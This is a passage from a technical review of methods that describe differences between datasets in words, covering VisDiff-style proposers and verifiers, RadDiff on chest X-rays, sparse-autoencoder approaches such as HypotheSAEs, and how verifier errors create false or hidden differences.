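All the proposers used Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model. The verifier was SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP. The table gives top-1 accuracy, with top-5 in brackets.

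| Method | Web-scraped | Annotation-filtered | CLIP-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, with verifier | 0.73 (0.88) | 0.56 (0.78) | 0.64 (0.80) |
| Captions, with verifier | 0.70 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.83) | 0.63 (0.81) |
| Subtracted embeddings, with verifier | 0.33 (0.45) | 0.20 (0.28) | 0.41 (0.55) |
| Images, one pass, no verifier | 0.64 (0.85) | 0.53 (0.70) | 0.49 (0.62) |

Using captions no longer has an advantage over using the images directly. Qwen3-VL accepts many separate images, so there is no need to shrink them into a grid, and skipping the captions makes the system simpler. Subtracting embeddings still works badly.

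The last row shows the results of a test of whether the verifier is still necessary. The model looked at 100 images from each set, then proposed and ranked the differences in a single pass. This was clearly worse on web images (0.64 against 0.73) but almost as good on the annotated driving images (0.53 against 0.56), a difference of less than two of the 60 pairs. Truetsch and colleagues attribute this to how clean the sets are, because 100 images are enough to show the difference between clean sets, but a verifier that checks every image helps when the sets are messier. Their tests with diluted sets are consistent with this explanation.

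The gap on the CLIP-filtered split (0.49 against 0.64) may also be partly due to how the images were chosen. CLIP selected them for their similarity to a keyword that is also the reference answer, so a verifier that measures similarity in much the same way may favour that keyword. The web images don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the verifier helps. A single pass can still be sensible for a quick look, since it can be orders of magnitude faster on large datasets. Truetsch and colleagues tested only openly available models, and a stronger model might need the verifier less.

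To compare pedestrians in Boston and Singapore, they used direct image input with a verifier. Because there was no reference answer, they looked for evidence for each of the top eight descriptions in nuImages' labels and public statistics. For example, "people wearing t-shirts" fits the climate, which averages 27.8 °C over the year in Singapore and 11.0 °C in Boston. For the claims about building work, they could use official figures on the two cities' workforces and economies. They concluded that all eight descriptions were valid.

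Some of this evidence is weak. A warm climate makes T-shirts likely, but nobody counted the T-shirts in the images, and figures for a whole city may not apply to one district. The nuImages labels are better evidence because they describe the images themselves. The eight descriptions contain at most four separate findings, since five of them concern construction.

The differences are also small. The descriptions about work vests, construction zones and T-shirts have AUROCs between 0.541 and 0.547. If we pick a random pedestrian from each city, "people wearing work vests" is closer to the one from Singapore only about 54% of the time. The description can still be right, because most people in both cities aren't wearing work vests. A perfect verifier answering yes or no would give the same score if vests were 8 percentage points more common in Singapore. The check covers only the differences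 that the system found, so it doesn't measure how many it missed.

### Chest X-rays

VisDiff uses general models trained on web images and captions, where everyday subjects such as dogs and wristwatches are common. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found it almost useless on chest X-rays, so in *RadDiff* they adapted it step by step.

Their benchmark, RadDiffBench, uses a public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. GPT-4o read some of these reports and suggested 150 contrasts, such as fluid around the right lung against no fluid. Radiologists kept the 57 that were clinically useful and graded 23 as easy, 21 as medium and 13 as hard. No existing program could reliably sort X-rays by arbitrary findings, so the researchers sorted them by their reports. A keyword search found likely reports, and GPT-4o mini read each one and assigned its X-ray to a set. Radiologists found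 these assignments almost perfectly accurate.

The table shows how the results changed as the researchers added components. The middle column gives the best score among all of a system's candidates, regardless of rank.

| System | Top-1, all 57 pairs | Best of all candidates | Top-1, 13 hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 2% | 29% | 0% |
| + captions from a radiology model (CheXagent) | 10% | 78% | 8% |
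| + radiology verifier (CheXzero) | 29% | 78% | 8% |
| + prompts written for radiology | 30% | 84% | 8% |
| + images alongside the captions | 33% | 87% | 0% |
| + feedback of the best 5 candidates | 44% | 89% | 15% |
| The same with the best 10 | 46% | 86% | 19% |
| + close-ups of relevant regions (full RadDiff) | 47% | 90% | 23% |

VisDiff's 2% is a single correct answer out of 57. The CheXagent captions raised the middle column from 29% to 78%, so the right description was usually among the candidates, but CLIP ranked it first only 10% of the time. Replacing CLIP with CheXzero, a similar model trained on chest X-rays, tripled that figure with the same proposals. The proposer and verifier both need domain knowledge, and good proposals help little if the verifier doesn't rank the right one first.

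The later components copy the way radiologists work. The system returns its best candidates to the proposer, which refines them after looking at the images again. In the full version, the proposer also marks the region of the X-ray that each candidate refers to and examines enlarged crops of these regions in the next round. Feedback clearly helped, raising accuracy from 33% to 44%. The evidence for the close-ups is weaker, since they added one correct answer to the 26 that the system got when ten candidates were fed back, while accuracy on medium pairs fell from 57% to 48%.

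The 23% score on hard pairs is three points out of 13, so one more correct answer would raise it to 31%. Some of these pairs may also be impossible to solve from single images. One contrasts stable with worsening consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but a radiologist needs an earlier X-ray to tell whether it has worsened. The benchmark includes such differences because the X-rays were sorted by their reports, which mention changes over time.

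Shen and colleagues also replaced CheXagent's captions with the radiologists' reports. Overall accuracy rose only from 47% to 51%, which they take to mean that CheXagent's captions are already good. But on hard pairs, it rose from 23% to 42%. This test overstates the system's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same reports to sort the X-rays. Even so, the system ranked the right description first only about half the time, although its candidates nearly always included that description. Ranking therefore seems to be the main remaining problem.

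The general procedure transfers to an expert field, but the models used in it may not. General models already cover driving better than radiology, and Truetsch and colleagues got up to 0.60 on annotated driving images without special training. Radiology also had specialised models that other fields may lack. A field without counterparts to CheXagent and CheXzero might start from around VisDiff's 2%, although the general models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in VisDiff and may need less adaptation.

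Results from specialised models still need careful interpretation. RadDiff compared pneumonia patients who died in hospital with patients who survived, matched by age and sex. The top differences included more tubes and catheters in those who died. Radiologists confirmed that the findings made clinical sense. But doctors insert these devices because a patient is already very ill, so they are more a sign of treatment than an early sign of danger. RadDiff also described more widespread cloudy areas in the lungs, which would be more useful for predicting who is at risk.

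### How reliable are the marks?

Language models graded the descriptions on all three benchmarks. Dunlap and colleagues had four people grade 200 descriptions, and their average grades had a correlation of 0.80 with GPT-4's. The correlation was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap. Word overlap is a poor guide because descriptions with no words in common, such as "people meditating" and "seated mindfulness practice", should sometimes count as the same answer.

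Truetsch and colleagues' judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, gave the same mark as a person 80.3% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to a correlation, which measures whether the judge's marks rise and fall with people's and can be high even if the judge is consistently too strict. Consistent strictness lowers the rate of identical marks, but that rate can still be high if many of the descriptions are plainly wrong and therefore easy to mark. Truetsch and colleagues checked their judge on descriptions from VisDiffBench, so we don't know whether it agrees with people as often about driving images.

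Some disagreements come from the marking rules. GPT-4 gave "Green apples" half a mark where the reference answer was "Green apples in a basket". Dunlap and colleagues consider this a mistake, since the apples in the other set were in baskets too and only the colour differed. Errors like this probably affect competing systems in similar ways, so large gaps between their scores are still meaningful, but gaps of two or three points are not.

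The radiology marks are the least certain. Shen and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the judge and relied on earlier studies outside radiology that had found model judges agreed with people. Marking X-ray descriptions takes medical knowledge. In one pair, a feeding tube had gone into the airway in set A and into the stomach in set B. RadDiff's output mentioned breathing tubes in the windpipe, and a judge has to know that a breathing tube is different from a feeding tube.

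Flora and colleagues score descriptions without a judge, by embedding the description and the reference answer and measuring their similarity. When they reran VisDiff with GPT-5 mini as its proposer, it scored 0.70, 0.65 and 0.52 on the easy, medium and hard pairs. These scores aren't comparable with the accuracies from 2023. Flora and colleagues also acknowledge that a description can earn a fair score even if it is true of both sets, such as "wedding dresses" when the sets show lace and satin wedding dresses.

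*VDiff-Bench* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test models on differences between two single images. People have checked the options, and a program can mark the answers exactly. But because the right answer is always among the options, the test measures whether a model can recognise a difference, not whether the model would have thought of it unaided.

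## Finding a difference numerically and naming it afterwards

In VisDiff and most similar methods, a model proposes differences after seeing a few dozen items, and a verifier then checks them. A difference that doesn't show in those items is never checked. Some researchers instead start by turning every item in both datasets into numbers and computing which numbers differ, and only then ask a language model to describe the difference. This way the search covers all the data, and the language model only has to say what one group of texts has in common.

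Dunlap and colleagues also tried this approach by subtracting embeddings, but it did badly because subtraction mixes every difference between the datasets together. Later methods look for separate numerical features that can each be described in a short phrase.

### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads a text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations. Most of these numbers respond to many unrelated things, so a researcher can't tell much from any one of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a longer one in which almost every entry is zero:

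$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here **x** holds the token's activations, and **a** is the longer list, whose entries researchers call features. The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. The second formula rebuilds **x** from the features alone. Training adjusts the weights *W* and **b** to minimise

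$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest features.

The design relies on a large collection of texts covering many concepts while each sentence covers only a few. Each feature therefore tends to represent one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. Nobody specifies which features the network should learn, so they have no names at first. Jiang and colleagues name a feature by showing a language model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, and asking what sets the first ten apart. This is itself a small dataset comparison, but it is easy because the feature has already sorted the phrases.

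To describe a whole document *d*, they take each feature's highest value on any token *t*:

$$v_i(d) = \max_{t \in d} a_i(t)$$

In an invented example, the feature "mentions lack of legroom" has the values 0, 0, 2.1, 0.4 and 0 on the five tokens of a short airline review, so its value for the review is the maximum, 2.1. A single mention is enough to activate the feature for the whole text, however long it is. But longer texts have more chances to activate any feature, so a difference in length alone between two datasets could look like many differences in content.

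If we count a feature as present in a document whenever at least one token activates it, we can compute a difference score for every named feature. One pass through the reading model checks a document for all the features, while an ordinary verifier needs a separate question for each pair of description and text.

### Comparing chatbots with 61,521 named features

Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the activations of Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B as it processed chatbot conversations. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have names. Llama only reads the texts being compared, so they can come from any other model or from people.

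To compare two datasets, the system subtracts each autoencoder feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other. It keeps up to 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring differences below 3 percentage points. A language model renames these features from fresh examples, because the original names are sometimes poor, and then merges the new names into at most ten descriptions. A model judge checks each description against every text, so the reported differences don't depend on the autoencoder.

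The researchers first tested the features on known differences. They compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from other genres, and chatbot replies with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in one of 13 tones. GPT-5 rated how well the names of the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. For action films, one name was "Action movie plot developments and dramatic confrontations", which is clearly right. For an "organized" tone, one name was "Q/A transition points in educational content", which scored 0.5.

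The researchers also gave both datasets to GPT-5 and asked for the top difference in one sentence. This scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. On these easy differences, the plain prompt did better than the autoencoder on one test and about as well on the other, even though it gave only one answer, compared with the autoencoder's five names.

The autoencoder did better on differences that nobody had planted. The researchers compared each of three chatbots with nine other leading models. They also compared a fine-tuned model with its original, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a notice that it was being evaluated or deployed. They adapted two baselines from earlier work. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists differences between replies to the same prompt. A model then summarises the lists in one baseline, and software clusters them in the other.

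On average, the autoencoder's descriptions had larger verified differences than either baseline's. In the comparisons with nine other models, more of its descriptions also passed the check, and together they covered more of the target model's distinctive replies. In the simpler comparisons, the autoencoder had no clear advantage on these two measures.

The autoencoder analysis found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than any of the nine other models. For example, in response to a riddle about how many eggs from a carton had left "the basket", Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket and answered several possible readings. It also invited further interaction 46 points more often than the next model, GPT-5. But the clustering baseline found the same 46-point gap, and both baselines described Grok-4 as anticipating ambiguities, with gaps of about 18 points.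 This example therefore doesn't show that autoencoders find things that prompting misses.

A larger difference isn't always more useful. When Gemini was told it was being evaluated, the autoencoder's descriptions of the change included using "The" to introduce a problem (18.8 points) and ending sentences with certain punctuation marks (15.5 points). The summarising baseline found more discussion of constraints, running time and edge cases (13.5 points), which most users would probably rather know about. The autoencoder selects features by the size of the difference, so a test that averages these sizes favours it.

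The saving in cost is clearer. The table gives the millions of tokens that each method used to generate its descriptions.

| Comparison | Autoencoder | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Evaluation or deployment notice against none | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

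The autoencoder used roughly two to eight times fewer tokens than the baselines, though these counts leave out its training, and a token doesn't cost the same on every model. It saves the most tokens when there are many datasets, because it reads each text once and reuses the checklist in every comparison, while the baselines have to read the texts again. Jiang and colleagues also used it to track changes across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and found that personalised offers of follow-up help began with GPT-4.1. They used the same features to trace a stock phrase in the model Tulu-3 to its training data.

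Kempf and colleagues later compared this method with their own pipeline on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In their pipeline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. They concluded that such simple baselines are competitive with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's advantage over Jiang and colleagues' baselines may therefore be partly due to how those baselines were built.

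### Optimising a vector and then finding the words

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, find differences numerically without a ready-made set of features. They build statistical models in which some of the parameters are descriptions instead of numbers. Given *K* descriptions φ and a weight *w* for each, the probability of drawing text *x* from the dataset is

$$p(x \mid \phi, w) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,[\![\phi_k]\!](x)\Big)$$

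where ⟦φ⟧(*x*) is 1 if the description is true of *x* and 0 otherwise. In their example, "is in English" has weight −5 and "is sports-related" has weight 3, so the model favours texts about sport in other languages. The researchers use the same building block for clustering, for tracking change over time, and for a classifier that tells groups of texts apart. The classifier amounts to a dataset comparison that fits several descriptions together.

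A computer can fit the weights by changing them a little at a time, but not the descriptions, because there is nothing halfway between "is in English" and "is sports-related". The researchers therefore temporarily replace each description with a vector, a list of numbers as long as a text's embedding. They use the dot product of this vector and the embedding in place of the 0 or 1, and the computer adjusts the vector until the model fits the data well.

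A language model then receives sample texts sorted by this product and proposes descriptions of what makes a text more likely to come late in the list. The method keeps the five descriptions that best match the product values and chooses the one that fits the data best. In each of ten further rounds, it removes the least useful description, optimises a new vector in its place, and names that vector.

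To test the method, the researchers sorted news articles into 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a place and a language. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of the texts a description picks out that are correct with the share of all correct texts that it picks out, and has a maximum of 1. The method scored 0.73, compared with 0.51 for asking a model for descriptions directly. On five clustering datasets, the method averaged 0.64 and asking directly averaged 0.27.

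The vector accounts for only part of this gain. When the method tried five random suggestions in each round instead of the five that best matched the vector, it still scored 0.68 and 0.56. Most of the improvement over prompting seems to come from testing many candidates on the data and keeping the useful ones, much as a verifier does.

In one application, the method compared prompts where people preferred Llama 3 70B's answer with prompts where they preferred Claude 3 Opus's. It found that Llama did better on open-ended questions and worse on technical questions and code, which matched a manual analysis by the people who had collected the votes. But the method is slow because a language model has to check every candidate description against every text. Some of the final descriptions also repeat each other.

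### HypotheSAEs

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this checking in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for descriptions that predict a target, such as a restaurant's rating or a speaker's party. It can compare two datasets if the target is which dataset a text came from.

They train a small autoencoder on the user's own texts, using one embedding for each text instead of activations for each token. It needs only 32 to 4,096 features because it covers a single subject area. A regression that sets most weights to zero then selects, say, the 20 features that best predict the target. Xu and colleagues also adjust for other variables at this step. GPT-4o suggests three names for each selected feature, based on ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that do so weakly. A smaller model checks which of 200 texts each name fits, and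 the system keeps the name that best matches the feature's activations.

Movva and colleagues measure a description by its separation score, which is the average target value among texts that fit the description minus the average among texts that don't. If the target is 1 for texts in dataset A and 0 for texts in dataset B, the separation score is how much more likely a text is to come from A when it fits the description than when it doesn't. The difference score instead measures how much more often the description is true of texts in A than of texts in B.

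The separation score partly answers Kempf and colleagues' objection that the difference score mixes frequency with reliability. With equal numbers of replies from each model, a rare habit that only one model has (8% against 0%) scores 0.52, while a common habit that barely distinguishes the models (54% against 46%) scores 0.08.

The researchers also proved how much a poor name can cost. If *S* is the size of the separation score, and the target lies between 0 and 1, then

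$$|S(\text{name}) - S(\text{feature})| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(P(\text{name false}),\, P(\text{feature inactive}))}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the name that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the name. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of texts and has a separation score of 0.30. If a name has precision 0.90 and recall 0.85, its score can be lower than the feature's by at most 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17, so it is at least 0.13. If recall falls to 0.60, the possible loss rises to 0.44, which is more than the feature's entire score, so the name's separation has to be measured directly on the data.

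To test the method on known answers, the researchers gave Wikipedia articles the same label if they belonged to any of five narrow topics, such as *Simpsons* episodes or Atlantic cyclones. The method had to find all five. It named two exactly and gave the other three names that were slightly too broad or too narrow. For example, it named one topic New York state routes when the topic was roads in the north-eastern United States.

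They also asked which descriptions predict clicks on headlines, restaurant ratings, and the party of speakers in the US Congress. Each method gave 20 descriptions per question, and they counted how many made a statistically significant contribution on new texts. The table compares HypotheSAEs with Zhong and colleagues' 2024 method, the topic model BERTopic, and HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model with labelled examples and refines its suggestions.

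| Method | F1 on five Wikipedia topics | Significant descriptions, out of 60 | Time for speeches (minutes) | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 45 | 18 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 23 | 3 | $0.19 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 0.15 | 24 | 905 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 20 | 575 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs processed 114,000 passages from speeches for this price, while the two slow methods used only 20,000. Writing just one name per feature and skipping the check lowers the cost to $0.15, with almost equally good results on the speeches.

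Movva and colleagues think HypotheSAEs finds more because it learns its features before it uses the target, so topics such as *Simpsons* episodes and cyclones are already separate. A vector fitted directly to the label can mix the five topics, which would make it hard to name. The comparison with prompting is not entirely fair, though, because HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o to name its features, while HypoGeniC used the weaker GPT-4o mini to propose its descriptions.

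HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, explaining 78% of their variation compared with 76% for HypotheSAEs. But its best descriptions included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices. However, six of its 15 significant descriptions for restaurants concern bad service or badly behaved staff, so the list is less varied than a reader might expect from the count.

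Earlier researchers had identified 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. In the speeches, these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues raised this to 0.74 by adding 33 descriptions from a larger run. One of the phrases was "oil companies", which Democrats used more. The matching description was about criticising oil companies, so a reader doesn't have to guess what the speakers thought of them.

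### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have done badly at other tasks. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) discusses two large studies with negative results. In one, researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and those that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the model's original activations. In the other, simple methods, including prompting, were better than autoencoders at detecting given concepts and at making a model write about them. After these results, a team at Google DeepMind gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

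Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tasks, somebody specifies the concept in advance. An autoencoder loses some information when it rewrites the activations, so it is at a disadvantage when a user can ask for the concept directly. They argue that autoencoders are more useful when the concept is unknown and has to be found, as in a dataset comparison. Unreliable features also do less harm there, because researchers can check each name on the data and discard the ones that fail.

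The same five people developed HypotheSAEs, so they have a stake in this argument. The evidence for it is mixed. It fits the HypotheSAEs results and the test by Xu and colleagues on bills in Congress, where finding differences numerically beat direct prompting. But identifying a film genre is also a search for an unknown concept, and in that test a single GPT-5 prompt beat the autoencoder by 0.90 to 0.75. A model can easily detect a difference that appears in almost every text. Autoencoders seem more likely to help when the difference is faint or when a user wants to compare many datasets.

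Autoencoders can work with known concepts. Jiang and colleagues searched text collections for given properties, such as a model being stuck in a repetitive loop. For that property, an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the autoencoder returned one that repeated itself. Overall, the autoencoder matched or beat the other search methods.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features from Google's Gemma 2 2B to detect AI-written text. On a test set from outside the training data, their detector had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.856 for a fine-tuned version of Gemma. The fine-tuned detector did better on familiar data, with an AUROC of 0.998 compared with 0.971. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders may also be useful for known concepts.

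Later checks only partly make up for unreliable features, because they can reject a false description but can't recover a difference that no feature captured.

### Missing features and wrong names

An autoencoder can only detect differences in the features it has. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test for hidden combinations of properties using an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and it found none of them. One combination involved Croatian text, but no feature's name contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". A version with about 65,000 features found some of the combinations, but its results were very noisy.

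About 4,000 features in Goodfire's autoencoder have no available name, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful ones. If so, someone who used the autoencoder to check a new model for dangerous behaviour could miss the differences they were looking for.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that autoencoders trained with different settings or random starting points often learn different features, so two of them could describe the same data differently. The features depend on the autoencoder's size too. Movva and colleagues explain that a small autoencoder might have one feature for reviews that mention prices, while a larger one has separate features for high and low prices. If the real difference is that reviews in one dataset mention prices more often, the larger autoencoder will split that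 difference between two features, and each may look unimportant.

Training the autoencoder on the user's own texts helps only if there are enough of them. Movva and colleagues measured how well they could predict the target at each stage of their method. For headlines, the AUROC fell by 0.08 when they replaced the embeddings with autoencoder features, and a larger autoencoder didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines. For restaurant reviews, most of the loss came when they replaced the features with names.

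A feature can capture a real difference and still get the wrong name. Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 restaurant features. For one feature, the best name was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", which explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst name, about the restaurant's attempts to deal with a complaint, explained 0.3%. A user who saw only the worst name would have concluded that the feature was unrelated to ratings.

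A feature's name can also sound right when the feature is unreliable. Goodfire's autoencoder has a feature for users asking for "mathematical or programming explanations". But when Jiang and colleagues searched a varied text collection for questions about programming, the autoencoder scored 0.197 out of 1, while an ordinary embedding with help from a language model scored 0.759.

Dugan and colleagues test whether each feature's name describes it well. Given only the name, a language model predicts how strongly each of 50 texts activates the feature. If the correlation between predicted and actual strength is below 0.7, they drop the feature. With autoencoders that they had trained further on relevant texts, dropping these features lowered AUROC on the unfamiliar test set only from 0.959 to 0.953. With the original autoencoders, AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.882, so some of the features without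 a good name had carried useful information.

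## Missed differences and false ones

A system that compares two datasets can miss a real difference or report one that doesn't exist. Many misses happen because the property is rare. VisDiff and the driving system based on it give the proposer three random samples of 20 images from each set. If 1% of the images in a set have some property, a sample of 20 contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Three samples raise this to 45%, so in more than half of runs the proposer is shown no image with the property.

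Some properties that matter for safety are far rarer than that. Truetsch and colleagues point out that only 42 of the 784,444 vehicles marked in nuImages are ambulances. Three random samples of 20 vehicles would together include an ambulance about 0.3% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the proposer would need a sample of about 56,000 vehicles.

Even if a property appears in the samples, they may not reveal which dataset has more of it. If 12% of pedestrians in A and 4% in B wear work vests, and we sample 20 pedestrians from each, B's sample will contain at least as many vests as A's about a quarter of the time.

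### Shuffled and diluted sets

Most benchmark scores come from clean sets, in which nearly every image fits the reference answer. Researchers have made these sets messier to see how much that changes the scores.

Dunlap and colleagues swapped images between the two sets and used "purity" to describe how distinct the sets remained. At 100% purity, no images are swapped. At 0%, half of each set is swapped, so both sets contain the same mixture. At 40%, 30% of each set is swapped, so a set of cats becomes 70% cats and a set of dogs becomes 30% cats. The difference score of "cats" is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In general, if a description fitted all of A and none of B before the swap, its difference score afterwards equals the purity.

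Truetsch and colleagues instead added images from a third set to both sides. Concentration is the share of original images that remain:

$$c = \frac{n_S}{n_S + n_D}$$

where *n*<sub>S</sub> is the number of original images in a set and *n*<sub>D</sub> the number added. Adding 300 images to a set of 100 gives a concentration of 0.25. The added images never show the target property, so a perfect description's difference score again equals the concentration. But the property is now uncommon in A and absent from B, whereas swapping leaves it fairly common in both. Truetsch and colleagues give the example of a new fad for pink cars, which would still leave most cars some other colour.

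VisDiff handled swapping well. On the 50 hard pairs, its top-1 accuracy fell from 63% with clean sets to 49% at 40% purity. In a dilution test on 39 pairs of driving images, accuracy held steady down to a concentration of about 0.5 and then dropped rapidly, and no method could reliably describe very sparse differences. At 0.5, half the images in A still show the property, a much larger share than in most real differences. The same system did find some small differences between pedestrians in Singapore and Boston.

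Unlucky sampling can't explain the whole drop. At a concentration of 0.1, three samples of 20 images contain a total of six target images on average, and 99.8% of runs include at least one. So the proposer usually receives examples of the property but may not identify it, or the verifier may rank another description higher.

Verifiers that use similarity scores have particular difficulty with rare properties. Suppose a description fits 1% of A and none of B, and each set has 8,000 images. A perfect yes-or-no verifier would match 80 images in A and none in B, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. The AUROC of a similarity score also depends on how the other 15,920 images are ordered. Its expected value is about 0.505, where 0.5 means no separation, and chance alone typically moves it by about 0.005. Continuous scores seemed to help on clean sets, but they may well be a handicap for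 rare properties.

Truetsch and colleagues' one-stage system, in which a model receives 100 images per set and ranks its own suggestions, lost accuracy much faster under dilution. Yet when they shuffled the sets completely, it still named the original difference in 35% of cases, while the two-stage systems fell to almost nothing. If A originally contained parked cars and B contained moving ones, each set is half parked and half moving after shuffling. The model can still distinguish the two kinds of image, and because it is prompted for a difference between the sets, it gives that one. But "parked cars" is now equally true of both sets, so its difference score is zero and the answer is a false positive. A verifier that averages over each whole set would measure no gap. For this reason, Truetsch and colleagues consider low concentration a better test than low purity.

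VisDiff's accuracy was also close to zero on fully shuffled sets. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this partly to a filter that discards any description whose similarity scores don't differ significantly between the sets. However, accuracy here only measures how often VisDiff described the original difference. A description of some other difference that didn't exist would also have scored zero, so the experiment doesn't show how often the filter lets a false description through.

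### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier's mistakes can create a difference where there is none. Suppose that "mentions good food" is true of 4% of the airline reviews in A and 4% of those in B. The verifier catches 90% of the true cases in both sets. It also wrongly says yes to 5% of the remaining reviews in A and 2% of those in B. The shares it reports are:

- A: 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.084
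- B: 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.055

The measured difference is 2.9 percentage points. With 1,000 reviews in each set, this is about 2.5 standard errors, which is significant by the usual test. With 10,000, it is eight standard errors, so collecting more data only makes the false difference look more certain.

Error rates could differ like this if the reviews in A were more enthusiastic. Zhong and colleagues warned their human annotators about this kind of mistake. "Really love the flight!!" doesn't mention breakfast, but a careless reader might count it as praise for breakfast because the two kinds of praise often occur together.

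False positives matter most when a property is rare, because almost every item lacks it and could be wrongly labeled as having it. If a verifier mislabeled one in every thousand nuImages vehicles as an ambulance, it would report about 784 false ambulances and at most 42 real ones.

Errors that are equally common in both sets do a different kind of harm. They multiply the true difference by

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

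where sensitivity is the share of true cases the verifier catches and specificity is the share of other cases it correctly rejects. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, *J* is 0.85, and a true difference of 8 points shows up as 6.8. Equal errors therefore hide differences, while unequal ones can invent or reverse them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which marking errors reversed a difference. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and a third model marked the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero. The marker's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. This is equivalent to comparing two datasets on the description "is correct". That is harder to check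 than "mentions legroom", so models should usually judge ordinary descriptions more accurately.

### Comparing the verifier with people

Zhong and colleagues' 2023 system, D5, used a verifier based on Flan-T5, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on 3,138 human judgements. To check the system's discoveries directly, they chose some and had paid annotators estimate the difference scores on new texts. The table shows seven of the 13 discoveries that they reported as valid, including all five from the paper's main table.

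| Description | More often true of | People | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | Obama's speeches than Trump's | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | Trump's speeches than Obama's | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Has an informal tone | One of two sets of model errors | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost airline than of Air Canada | 0.16 | 0.38 |
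| Mentions children or family | Women's happy moments than men's | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Discusses the coronavirus | Headlines from 2020 than from 2019 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Uses vivid imagery and metaphors | One cluster of poems than other poems | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The verifier's score was higher than the human score for all 13, averaging 0.29 compared with 0.12. The rank correlation between the two was 0.71, so the verifier's scores are a reasonable guide to which differences are larger, but not to how large they are.

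One likely reason is that the system keeps the descriptions its verifier scores highly, and these tend to be the ones the verifier overrates. Another experiment in the paper supports this. Zhong and colleagues trained Flan-T5 to propose descriptions that Flan-T5 itself scored highly. Flan-T5's average score for the new proposals rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but the human score rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

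The human scores may also be somewhat too low, because annotators could give uncertain answers such as "likely yes" or "neutral". These answers pull both sets' averages towards the middle, which shrinks the difference between them.

The *p*-values differ even more than the scores. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference. For the description about fair treatment of immigrants, the verifier's *p*-value was about 10⁻⁷³ and the one from human judgments was about 10⁻⁴. The verifier's *p*-value comes from many more texts, but it assumes that the verifier judged all of them correctly, so it only rules out an unlucky choice of texts.

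### Correcting the verifier with human labels

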